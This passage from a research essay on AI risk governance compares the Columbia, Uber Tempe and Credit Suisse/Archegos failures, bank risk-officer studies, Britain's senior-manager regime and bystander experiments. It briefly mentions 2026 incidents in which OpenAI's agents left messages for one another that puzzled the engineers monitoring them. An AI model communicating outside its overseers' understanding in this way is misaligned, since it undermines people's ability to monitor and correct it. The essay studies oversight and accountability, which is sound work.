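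This was partly a gap in ownership. Under NASA's procedures, an unusual debris strike should have led to a formally designated team with defined roles, but nobody designated the Debris Assessment Team in this way. The team had a deadline but no manager responsible for getting it what it needed, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that no mission manager appeared to "own" its work.

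But the risk as a whole did have an owner, the Shuttle programme manager, who was responsible for the Shuttle's overall safety. The programme also controlled the schedule, budget and technical requirements, and the waivers that allowed a Shuttle to fly without meeting those requirements. This combination of responsibility and control is close to ISO's definition of a risk owner. Columbia is therefore a difficult case for the view that a company only needs to name an owner and give that person enough power.

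The programme's managers also had a launch schedule to keep. NASA was trying to deliver a section of the International Space Station by a fixed date. Its rules required it to resolve serious problems before the next flight, so if the foam was dangerous, the next launch, about a month away, would slip. Ham was due to help manage that launch. During Columbia's flight she asked for the reasoning NASA had used to keep flying after an earlier foam strike, and wrote that it "was lousy then and still is". The board took her interest as a sign that she was already thinking more about later flights than about Columbia.

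An owner who can also waive the rules may get used to waiving them. NASA listed 4,222 hazards that could destroy a Shuttle and its crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review.

The photographs might have saved the crew. At the board's request, NASA studied what it could have done if managers had learned before the seventh day of the flight that the wing was badly damaged. Staff working around the clock could have had another Shuttle, Atlantis, ready by February 10, five days before the air in Columbia would have become unsafe. NASA judged a rescue challenging but feasible. It would have needed a flawless countdown and a second crew willing to risk the same kind of foam strike.

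### An authority outside the programme

The board's main remedy for this conflict was an independent technical authority. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted in Warwick's report for FlightGlobal. The authority would control the technical requirements, and only it could waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that each Shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

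Under this arrangement, the programme manager would still run the flights but could no longer relax the rules for them. Similarly, an AI developer could let the product head own the hacking risk, while a separate body with its own budget decided whether a model had crossed a danger limit and whether the company could make an exception. The product head then couldn't rewrite the limits that Campos and colleagues propose.

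The Columbia Accident Investigation Board supported its recommendation with examples of organisations that already separated technical authority from cost and schedule. The US Navy had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force, reported a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. These figures are encouraging but don't isolate the effect of independence. The Navy also trains its crews unusually hard, and commercial companies may have been flying newer or cheaper rockets. The board also picked organisations it already knew to be successful.

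NASA had received similar advice after the Shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, when a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office but left each space centre with its own safety organisation. By 2003, programmes were paying for the services of the safety staff meant to oversee them, and the programme manager had a safety staff of one. *Organizational Structure*, part of NASA's follow-up to the Columbia report, conceded that the agency's safety and engineering organisations "lack authority and independence".

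NASA then set up a separate technical authority. The Shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew before it retired in 2011, but this is weak evidence that the new authority worked. NASA had lost two Shuttles in 113 flights. At that rate, it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing the next 22 safely. NASA also began inspecting the heat shield in orbit, which could have prevented a repeat of the accident no matter who granted the waivers.

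### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time the software determined that a crash was imminent, the car could no longer avoid her, and Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking just to make a crash less severe. The system relied on the operator in the driver's seat to step in. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked up about one second before the impact.

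Uber had removed two other safeguards. It turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking when Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars interfered with each other. In the autumn of 2017, Uber had also cut the people in each car from two to one, after a new tablet simplified the second person's work. The company called this an operational decision that allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

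Each change had an understandable reason, but together they left one person as the last protection against software that Uber knew was unfinished. Somebody needed to consider their combined effect. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. The head of operations also had the duties of a safety manager. The risk therefore had a named owner, but that person was also responsible for running the tests.

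Uber's operators also knew about a danger that its software did not account for. They told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained them to watch for it. Yet the software did not allow for the possibility that a pedestrian outside a crosswalk was trying to cross the road. An owner responsible for both the software and the road tests would have had good reason to ask why the software did not match the training.

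Supervision of the operators was weak too. Uber banned them from using phones and had a camera facing them, but managers checked the video infrequently, usually after someone reported a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, and Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the operator in the Tempe crash. In the Australian guidance's terms, she was running a control, but nobody regularly checked that it worked.

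The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to address "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works, as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

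Prosecutors said in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. They charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The case partly fits Thompson's worry about blame falling on people with little control, because the operator had not chosen to work alone or turned off Volvo's automatic braking. But the NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force if she had been watching the road.

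Uber stopped its road tests the next day. It resumed them in December 2018 on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 miles an hour, down from 45. Each car had two people again. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber's software could now brake hard even when it was too late to prevent a crash, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing in the middle of a block. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg.

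Better software might therefore have saved her without any change to the organisation chart. But Uber made these improvements, including simple ones such as adding a second operator, only after she died. The case for a separate safety owner is that they might have asked for these improvements earlier.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion after Archegos Capital Management, the private investment firm of former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang, defaulted in March 2021. The bank's prime services unit had financed Archegos's large bets on shares and held collateral in case those bets went wrong. Four of the bank's directors then oversaw a three-month investigation by the law firm Paul, Weiss, and the bank published the findings as *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (Credit Suisse, 2021).

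A bank sets limits on how much it is prepared to lose if a client fails. Credit Suisse let Archegos exceed its limits. *What does Credit Suisse investigation into Archegos fiasco reveal?* (Moharkan, 2021) quotes the investigation's finding of a failure to control these excesses "across both lines of defense", meaning the business and the risk department. The investigators blamed supervisors in both for not doing their jobs properly.

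According to Bloomberg, the investigators concluded that the bank's systems had identified the risks but that prime services "systematically ignored" them. In the days before Archegos collapsed, the bank returned $2.4 billion of collateral to it, equal to more than two-fifths of the eventual loss.

The warnings also did not reach senior management. *Credit Suisse report into $5.5 billion Archegos loss* (Hetzner, 2021) reports that senior management was unaware of the bank's exposure until the collapse. One level down, two co-heads each believed that the other ran the relevant business, according to Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse’s Archegos disaster*. A risk analyst could have reported the problem to either co-head and reasonably assumed that it had reached its owner. Schuett advises AI developers against splitting responsibility in this way.

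But a single head might not have behaved very differently. According to Euromoney, the main lesson was that the business feared losing a client more than the danger the client posed. Euromoney also criticised the risk department for not being tough enough. Having two lines gives a bank little protection if the second challenges the first but backs down whenever an important client might leave.

The investigators recommended a "culture of responsibility, accountability, and respect for controls". Bloomberg reported that the bank removed nine executives, punished 23 people in all and recovered about $70 million in pay. The recovered pay was a little over 1% of the loss, but averaged about $3 million a person. The threat of such penalties evidently did not restrain the staff involved, either because they did not expect them or because they did not expect Archegos to fail.

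Even making individuals legally responsible had limited effect. Britain's Senior Managers Regime covered Credit Suisse's prime services executives in London. According to *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority found that these executives had fulfilled their duties by signing a service agreement with colleagues in the United States. Regulators still strongly criticised the bank's oversight of the risk it had recorded in London. An AI developer with a named executive in Dublin and its researchers in San Francisco could easily end up with a similar arrangement.

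The same article criticises the investigation itself, because the bank had commissioned it and the findings largely validated what the bank had already done. The findings were harsh, describing a "fundamental failure of management and controls" (Reuters, 2021), but directors who commission an inquiry have an interest in where it puts the blame.

### What the owners lacked

| Question | Columbia | Tempe | Archegos |
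|---|---|---|---|
| Was an owner named? | Yes, the programme manager, though nobody owned the damage analysis | The head of operations, as an extra duty | Yes, but two co-heads each thought the other was in charge |
| Did the owner have authority? | Yes, over schedule, budget, requirements and waivers | Over the road tests; it is less clear for the software | Yes, the business could have kept the collateral or reduced its exposure |
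| Did the owner have the information? | Partly; managers knew about the strike but heard little about the engineers' doubts | It was scattered between operators, supervisors and programmers | The business and risk staff had it, but senior management did not |
| Did the owner gain by acting? | No, a serious foam problem would have delayed the next launch | Probably not; a second person in each car meant fewer cars on the road | No, the business risked losing the client |

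In all three cases, acting on the risk would have interfered with something the people in charge were trying to achieve. Lack of authority explains much less of their failure to act, because NASA's managers could have obtained the photographs with a telephone call and Credit Suisse's could have refused to return the collateral. The volunteer's dilemma predicts this failure when owners lose by acting.

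Incentives matter, but so does naming an owner. At Credit Suisse, the confusion between the co-heads could have stopped a warning even if both had wanted to hear it. If NASA had assigned a manager to the Debris Assessment Team, that manager could have told Ham that the request was genuine.

### Hindsight and the urge to reorganise

Investigators know which warning turned out to matter, but the people they investigate didn't know that at the time. One section of foam had come off on about a tenth of the Shuttle flights with pictures, and those Shuttles had returned safely. On January 27, five days before the Columbia accident, the engineers at one meeting all agreed that their completed analysis showed no danger to the flight, although most of the structural engineers still wanted photographs. The managers were careless about the uncertainty, but they did not overrule experts who had predicted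 a disaster.

To guard against hindsight bias, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board invited the researcher David Woods to speak about it and tried to reconstruct how each foam strike had looked to NASA staff at the time. The National Academies warn that hindsight matters most when investigators look only at the incident itself, perhaps because of a lawsuit or disciplinary action. That warning applies particularly to Archegos, where the bank was deciding whom to punish.

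Theories can also distort an inquiry. Reiman and Rollenhagen observe that when an accident seems to disprove a theory of safety, someone may reinterpret it in hindsight to fit the theory. Theories about ownership are especially easy to defend this way. Investigators can blame divided ownership when two people were in charge, as at Credit Suisse, or a lack of independent checks on the owner when one programme was in charge, as at NASA. Either explanation may be right, but no single accident gives much support to a theory that can explain every accident.

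*The imperfections of accident analysis*, by Hollnagel and Macleod, argues that finding a cause is a social process that can never be completely free of bias. It also points out that people constantly make small adjustments to get their work done, trading thoroughness for speed, and that most of these adjustments succeed. Ham was probably making such an adjustment when she relied on a trusted expert who told her the foam was harmless. An inquiry that studied only Columbia could not show how often the same habit had saved NASA from wasting time on false alarms.

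Inquiries also tend to recommend new structures. The Columbia board considered changing NASA's policies and procedures, or grounding the Shuttle, before deciding that a new structure had the best chance of success. It had good reason to look beyond individuals, since many investigators stop after blaming the last person to touch the machine. But a new office is also attractive because it is much easier to describe in a recommendation, and to check on later, than a change in how curious managers are.

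Some findings are less vulnerable to hindsight because people made them before the Columbia accident. NASA's inspector general complained in March 2001 that two Shuttle safety jobs overlapped and reported to different managers. Independent reviewers had also told NASA that its safety staff needed to be a true oversight body again. These warnings show that weaknesses in the safety structure were visible before the accident, but they don't prove that a better structure would have prevented it.

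### How much these cases resemble an AI developer

Uber's road tests are the closest match for the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In each case, a technology company tested unfinished software where it could harm outsiders, and relied on safeguards that nobody had checked closely enough. An operator who watches a car drive itself for hours has a similar job to an engineer who watches mostly harmless alerts from thousands of AI agents. But Uber could list most of the dangers of driving, whereas the messages OpenAI's agents left for one another puzzled the people who first saw them.

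AI companies whose leaders can change their own safety frameworks face a problem similar to NASA's difficulty with waivers. The Shuttle had detailed specifications, so engineers could see that falling foam violated the design. AI developers have few such specifications for how a model should behave, so a technical authority would have to write many of the rules before it could refuse to waive them. It would also face more pressure to approve exceptions than one at NASA, because AI developers have competitors about to release rival models, while NASA had no competitor about to launch a rival Shuttle.

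Credit Suisse is the closest match for the three lines model, which Schuett recommends to AI developers and the European Code largely follows. The comparison is discouraging because the bank was risking its own money and still let a client exceed its limits. Most AI developers have less reason to be careful, because the risk is to the safety of outsiders.

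## What statistical studies of banks and insurers show

Finance is the best place to find out whether three lines of defence usually help, which a single case like Credit Suisse's can't show. Listed American banks disclose who their senior officers are and what the five best-paid executives earn. Their share prices give a daily measure of trouble, and the crisis of 2007–2008 hit all of them at about the same time. Researchers can therefore compare banks that did badly with banks that did well, which an accident investigator usually can't do.

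The studies cover three arrangements that are easy to confuse. A named owner answers for a risk and has the power to manage it. An independent challenger criticises the owner's decisions and reports to somebody else. A powerful risk function has enough rank, money and access to restrain the business. A bank can have any of these without the others. Most of the statistics concern chief risk officers, who usually don't own the risks they watch, so the findings are mainly evidence about independent challengers and powerful risk functions. The closest evidence on naming an owner comes from a set of British rules for senior bankers, and it is much weaker.

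### Powerful risk functions

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed companies that own banks. Together these companies held 78% of the assets of the American banking system at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, the researchers scored the strength of a bank's risk management on six points:

- whether it had a chief risk officer;
- whether that officer was an executive;
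- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives;
- the officer's pay as a share of the chief executive's;
- whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance;
- whether that committee met more often than the average one.

Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six points into one index using principal component analysis, a statistical technique that gives more weight to points that tend to rise and fall together. This meant they did not have to decide which points mattered most. The pay figures are rough because the officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of the observations. For the rest, they used a figure based on another executive's pay.

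The study's main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7% across the sample. When a bank's index was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk the next year was 5.4% lower compared with other banks, and 13.2% lower compared with the same bank at other times. The average loss on a bad day would fall from 4.7% to about 4.4% or 4.1%, a useful but modest improvement.

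Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during the crisis. A higher index was linked to smaller holdings of risky mortgage securities, but that link disappeared once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the very largest banks' disproportionately large holdings. The results therefore don't show that risk officers kept their banks out of these securities.

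The main difficulty is that a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and hire a strong risk officer, which makes the officer seem responsible for the lower risk. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture, but it doesn't help if a bank becomes more careful one year and both cuts its risks and promotes its risk officer.

Ellul and Yerramilli addressed this by using changes at other banks. Between 1998 and 2000, after a financial crisis in Russia and a change in American banking law, banks generally strengthened their risk management. For each bank, they calculated the average improvement at other banks of similar size and used it to predict that bank's own index from 2001 onwards. Other banks' decisions should not reflect this bank's appetite for risk, and a higher predicted index was still associated with lower tail risk. The method would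 mislead if something else had affected all banks of a certain size, such as closer supervision of the largest.

Ellul and Yerramilli think growing caution explains some of the result, but conclude that it cannot explain all of it. They also found that banks with large losses in 1998 did not strengthen their risk management afterwards more than other banks did, and that their risk management remained weaker over the following decade. This suggests that culture matters a good deal.

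It is also unclear which part of the index matters. During the crisis, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with a better board committee, while higher profits were associated with a better-paid risk officer. In comparisons of each bank with itself over time, neither part had a clear effect alone, so a company that wanted to copy the safer banks would have to copy everything the index measures.

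### Whom the risk officer reports to

Independence is easier to isolate in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012). In a sample of 372 American banks, neither having a chief risk officer on the executive board nor having a risk committee made a clear difference to share returns between July 2007 and December 2008. For 85 mostly larger banks, Aebi and colleagues also recorded whether the risk officer reported to the board of directors or to the chief executive.

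After adjusting for size, capital and other features, banks whose risk officer reported to the board had returns 24 to 33 percentage points higher than banks with neither reporting line, while banks whose officer reported to the chief executive had returns 28 to 37 points lower. The average bank in this group lost 26% of its value in the crisis, so each difference was about as large as the average loss.

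That is hard to believe because the groups were so small. Only seven of the 85 banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. If one of the seven had done 70 points better for unrelated reasons, it would have raised the group's average by 10 points. Aebi and colleagues also had no equivalent of Ellul and Yerramilli's test using other banks. A board that insists on hearing from its risk officer directly may well be more careful in other ways.

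Their results on committees are more believable because they are less flattering. Among the 85 banks, those with a risk committee did worse than those without one unless the committee met often. The estimated break-even point was six or seven meetings a year, but the average committee met about four times.

Banks with more independent directors did not do better either. In some comparisons they had worse returns during the crisis, as did banks whose directors had more experience in finance. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed banks to take risks that shareholders liked at the time. A challenger who is independent of management can still want the company to take more risk.

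### When the law requires a risk officer

In both studies the banks had chosen their own arrangements. After the crisis, the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 took away some of that choice by requiring listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer as well. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, in *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, found no evidence that either requirement changed how risky the banks were.

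The researchers compared banks that had to create a risk committee or appoint a risk officer with banks that already had them when the law passed. Both groups had to obey the rest of the law, so a difference between them should reflect the new committee or officer. For committees, the researchers also compared banks just above the $10 billion line with banks just below it. Too few banks were near the $50 billion line to do the same for risk officers.

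*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarises the results, which are based on data from 2005 to 2018 and five measures of risk, including share price volatility, tail risk and bad loans. Of 120 statistical tests, 3% showed significantly lower risk, 14% showed significantly higher risk and 83% showed no clear change. The researchers had foreseen that risk might rise, because bankers who trust their new overseers may feel safe taking bigger bets. Sagan made a similar argument about guards at nuclear sites.

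An earlier version, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), found that risk fell after the law passed, but not because of the committees and officers. Simply comparing banks before and after the law would have made the committees and officers seem responsible for the drop.

This is the best-designed of the three studies, and it counts against the idea that creating a post reduces risk. It is weaker evidence against the idea that a powerful risk function does. The Act required banks to have an officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli measured how senior and well paid that officer was. Every bank in their sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, including the ones that did badly. Banks that appointed an officer only when the law forced them to may also have chosen someone who wouldn't challenge their decisions. Ellul and Yerramilli found some of the clearest benefits during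 a banking crisis, and there was no crisis in the years after the law.

Research on enterprise risk management at insurers has produced a similar disagreement. Hoyt and Liebenberg (2011) found that insurers that used it had a higher market value than those that didn't. McShane, Nair and Rustambekov (2011) found no further gain when insurers moved beyond traditional risk management, which deals with each type of risk separately. Both findings could be right if insurers benefit from managing each risk competently but gain little more from combining them in one process. Market value is a poor measure of safety, since investors can favor a company because of the risks it takes.

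### Naming the manager in Britain

In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards complained that senior bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. It concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". This led to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016.

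The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, sets out the regime's requirements in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). A bank's most senior decision-makers need a regulator's approval before they start. Each has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to control the part of the business they answer for. The bank must also give the regulator a map showing how these responsibilities fit together. The bank itself must certify every year that more junior staff who could do significant damage are fit for their jobs.

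This is close to what ISO means by risk ownership, because it makes people who already have authority accountable. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would have to tell a regulator which executive is accountable for the hacking risk. If the filter failed, that executive would have to show what they had done to prevent the failure.

In the PRA's evaluation, about 95% of the roughly 120 firms and senior managers who answered its survey said the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better. The survey's main weakness is that a regulator was asking the firms it supervises whether its rules work, and the PRA itself advises caution for this reason. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the survey covered less than a tenth of the institutions concerned. That matters less, because if the PRA had picked 120 firms at random and all had answered candidly, the result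 would be accurate to within about four percentage points.

A survey by the Banking Standards Board, an independent body, gave less positive results. In 2016, 58% of bank employees agreed that their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong. By 2019 the figure had improved to 66%, but a third of employees still did not agree. The survey had no comparison group of banks outside the regime.

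The PRA's records of what firms and regulators did are more sobering.

| Possible consequence | What the PRA reported |
|---|---|
| Refusal of a senior appointment | No formal refusals, although firms withdrew 98 applications in the year to September 2020 |
| Discipline by the firm | 16 notifications about senior managers in about four and a half years, for some 7,850 posts |
| Loss of pay | Nearly 400 events led firms to cut somebody's variable pay in 2014–2018, but no sign that the regime added to this |
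| Investigation by the PRA | 26 individuals since January 2016; completed cases mainly concerned older rules |

Sixteen notifications work out at roughly one a year for every 2,200 posts. A senior manager who knew this would hardly worry about being punished. But a rule that frightened everyone into behaving well would also lead to few punishments, so we can't tell from the low number whether the regime works. The insiders interviewed for *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024) disagreed about whether it does.

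According to those interviews, the regime led some managers to take decisions more conscientiously and document them more clearly, while others became defensive, called in lawyers or avoided risk to protect themselves. *SMCR*, a survey report by the banking trade body UK Finance, likewise found that managers understood their accountability clearly, but some respondents thought the rules had made firms concentrate on recording decisions. This is close to what Rosenbacke and colleagues expect from people with a lot of personal exposure. Hickman and Brener's interviewees generally saw little impact on recruitment, which had been a feared side effect.

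Australia introduced a comparable regime for bank executives. Sheedy and Canestrari‐Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, surveyed staff and held 41 interviews across 15 organisations. They found that executives felt more accountable and that this encouraged more diligent work. Like the British surveys, their evidence is limited to how people say they feel and behave.

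There seems to be no study of whether naming senior managers reduced banks' losses. One reason is that all British banks joined the regime in the same month, leaving no similar British banks to compare them with. Insurers came fully under the regime in December 2018 and most other financial firms a year later, so researchers could in principle compare early and late joiners. Insurers would be a poor choice, though, because their senior staff were already under a similar interim regime. *Reforming Bank Culture* (Hickman, 2023) concludes that the regime is sound in principle but falls short in practice. Without a comparison between firms, that conclusion remains a judgement about how the regime operates.

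The British government has meanwhile moved to reduce the paperwork and delay the regime causes. *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025) credited the rules with a key role in improving standards, but proposed taking the certification of less senior staff out of legislation and changing how regulators approve senior appointments in advance. The argument for reform was based on these burdens and did not depend on any finding that named managers had failed to make banks safer.

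### Did the three lines fail, or did banks fail to use them?

The same parliamentary commission criticised the three lines model for giving banks a false sense of security. A bank with a business line, a risk department and an audit department could believe that somebody was catching its mistakes, even if the risk department lacked the standing to challenge anyone.

Defenders of the three lines model reply that it is a good model that banks implemented badly. Risk.net's *The three lines of defence* reports that senior risk managers at a London conference called it "perfect" and "hugely flawed", and some called it both. Their complaints were mostly practical. Banks reward the first line for taking risks. The second line can give in too easily to the people who earn the profits, or become too distant from them to help. It is also unclear where specialists such as information security staff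 belong. Risk.net concludes that the independence of risk managers and auditors matters more than the organisation chart, and that regulators have become too prescriptive about the chart.

The bank studies give this reply some support. Ellul and Yerramilli found lower tail risk at banks where the risk function had standing within the bank. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no benefit from a legal requirement simply to have a risk function.

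But the reply is also too convenient. If every failure counts as bad implementation, no failure can count against the model. Banks' tendency to implement it badly is predictable, because the first line brings in the money. A company that adopts the three lines without changing what it pays the first line for should expect the same problem. The model is better thought of as a description of who should challenge whom, and a company that adopts it still has to give the challengers enough power to affect decisions.

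### What carries over to AI developers

The Dodd-Frank result probably applies best to AI developers, because it concerns how companies respond when outsiders require them to create a post, which isn't specific to banking. Most of the developers that SaferAI scored could earn a better mark, and move closer to the European Code's example, by appointing an executive risk officer, but judging by the evidence from banks, the appointment alone may change very little.

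Outsiders could use Ellul and Yerramilli's index to ask better questions, such as whether a developer's head of risk is an executive, how that person's pay compares with the chief executive's, and how often the board's safety committee meets. A developer could publish the answers without revealing anything about its models. Outsiders would still learn little about who owns a risk, because none of the index's six items covers who accepts a risk or who can stop a launch.

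The benefits these researchers measured may not carry over to AI developers at all. Tail risk is the risk of a large loss to the bank's own shareholders, whereas most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on outsiders. An AI developer could have a risk function that scores as well as any bank's and use it mainly to protect itself.

Directly measuring whether clear risk ownership reduces serious accidents would take far too long. Suppose that a developer without clear risk owners has a 10% chance of a serious accident each year, and that clear ownership halves it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 430 company-years of data from each kind of developer. With ten developers of each kind, that would take 43 years. Comparing developers just above and below the revenue threshold in California's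 law would be no easier, because probably only a handful are close to it.

Near misses would be quicker to study than accidents. If half of the developers without clear risk owners had at least one near miss in a typical year, and clear ownership halved that proportion, a study of the same 20 companies could detect the difference in five or six years. Someone outside the companies would have to count the near misses, as with accidents.

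## What experiments show about shared and individual responsibility

For more than fifty years, psychologists and economists have studied responsibility without waiting for accidents, by staging the same small emergency many times and choosing at random who faces it alone. Their results support part of the case for naming an owner, since individuals usually do less when they share a responsibility. But groups often get the job done anyway, and holding people accountable for a decision improves it only under fairly narrow conditions.

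### Alone with an emergency

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students in separate rooms to discuss personal problems over an intercom. The other voices each student heard were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, choking and asking for help. The students could not hear what anyone else was doing about it. Darley and Latané varied how many other people each student believed were listening, and timed how long the student took to leave the room and tell someone.

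| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students who reported before the fit ended | Average time | Chance that at least one listener in such a group reports by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column is a calculation, because each group contained only one real student. It assumes that listeners act independently. Each student was much less likely to act in a larger group, but the victim's chance of getting help by the end of the fit hardly changed. Help came more slowly in the larger group. After 45 seconds, the chance that a victim had received help was about 50% with one listener and zero with five. That delay could matter a great deal if a filter is failing while attackers are using the model.

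Darley and Latané did not think the silent students were indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, and they seemed not to have decided whether to help. When 65 students later ticked the thoughts they had had during the fit, 26 ticked that they "didn't know exactly what was happening", more than chose any other thought. The OpenAI engineers who saw agents leaving messages in May 2026 were apparently in a similar position.

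Fischer, Krueger and colleagues combined the results of many such studies in *The Bystander-Effect* (2011). They confirmed that the presence of others makes an individual less likely to help, but found that the effect shrinks in dangerous emergencies. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, described in *The Psychologist*, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50% of those who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those sitting with someone else. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%.

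If two people had each acted at those rates, the woman facing the small man would have received help only 12% of the time, far less often than with one witness. The woman facing the large man would have received help 64% of the time, more often than with one witness. Danger probably makes it obvious that somebody needs help. By analogy, a named owner should matter most for warnings that look minor or ambiguous, such as the GPT-4o testers' feeling that something was slightly off.

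### Testing the volunteer's dilemma

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, tested the formula's predictions in a laboratory. As predicted, individuals volunteered less in larger groups. Contrary to the formula, larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteer at all.

*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) reports a larger test with 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia, who each chose only once whether to volunteer. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost €5 or €8. At the lower cost, 31% volunteered in groups of three and 21% in a group of about 100. The theory predicts less than 1% for a group that size. It also predicts that about half of such groups will have no volunteer, but all 16 groups with at least 15 members had at least one. Groups of three had at least one only 67%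 of the time at the lower cost and 41% at the higher.

This weakens one argument for naming an owner. The formula predicts that ten unassigned employees will do worse than two, but in these experiments larger groups did better because some people volunteered even when it was not in their interest. Campos-Mercade, in *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect*, similarly found that in larger groups each individual helped later and less often, but people in need received help sooner and more often. The finding fits a model in which some bystanders are altruistic and others selfish.

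Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, offers a rule that reconciles much of the evidence. One person alone is more likely than a group to produce a good result if most people would do the right thing, but a group is more likely to if most would not, because it has more people who might act. A company should therefore be more willing to rely on a single owner when it has good reason to think the owner will act. If a launch bonus makes that doubtful, the company needs other people who can raise the alarm.

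Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) ran the test closest to ordinary work, reported in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*. They hired more than 2,000 people through an online job site to check comments for hate speech, then asked for volunteers to do a second batch. In teams, everyone received a €0.90 bonus if anybody volunteered. About 53% of team members volunteered, with no clear difference between teams of 3, 30 and 300. Among workers whose bonus depended only on their own decision, 68% volunteered.

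People were more willing to do the job when they worked alone, as advocates of individual ownership would expect. But a lone worker still declined 32% of the time, while a team of three would have had no volunteer only about 12% of the time. The problem in larger teams was wasted effort, since about 150 people in a team of 300 offered to do a job that needed one.

Hillenbrand and colleagues suspected that the work's purpose was the reason team size had not mattered. In a follow-up with 338 people, they told some workers that nobody would use the extra ratings. Of these workers, 72% volunteered in teams of three and 55% in teams of 30. When the work was useful, the figures were 73% and 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. With samples this small, the two drops are too similar to establish that purpose changed the effect of team size.

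These experiments apply better to reporting problems than to accepting risks. One volunteer is enough to raise an alarm, and duplicate alarms do little harm. Accepting a risk requires someone whose approval is needed, and ten people who could have objected are no substitute. None of the experiments compared a group with a person who had been given the job in advance. A lone witness resembles a named owner, but has no authority and no duty to explain their actions afterwards.

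### When having to explain a decision helps

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed psychological research on when accountability reduces errors of judgement, has no effect on them or makes them worse. Tetlock later summarised the findings for Government Executive (2017): "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

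For accountability to help, people must know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves. They must also respect the audience without knowing its views, and feel no pressure to justify something they have already said or done. They then tend to look for objections that a well-informed critic might raise, and to pay more attention to evidence that doesn't fit their view.

According to the summary of Tetlock's early work in Psych Safety's *Accountability*, people generally want the approval and respect of those they answer to. If they know what those people want to hear, the easiest course is to agree. If they have already committed themselves to a decision, they may defend it instead of reconsidering it. A head of product who must justify a release to a chief executive known to want it could therefore think less critically than one who doesn't have to justify it to anyone.

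Some evidence of this comes from professionals. *Do the Right Thing* had staff from several advertising agencies take part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability could encourage them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the groups they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

### Judging the process or the outcome

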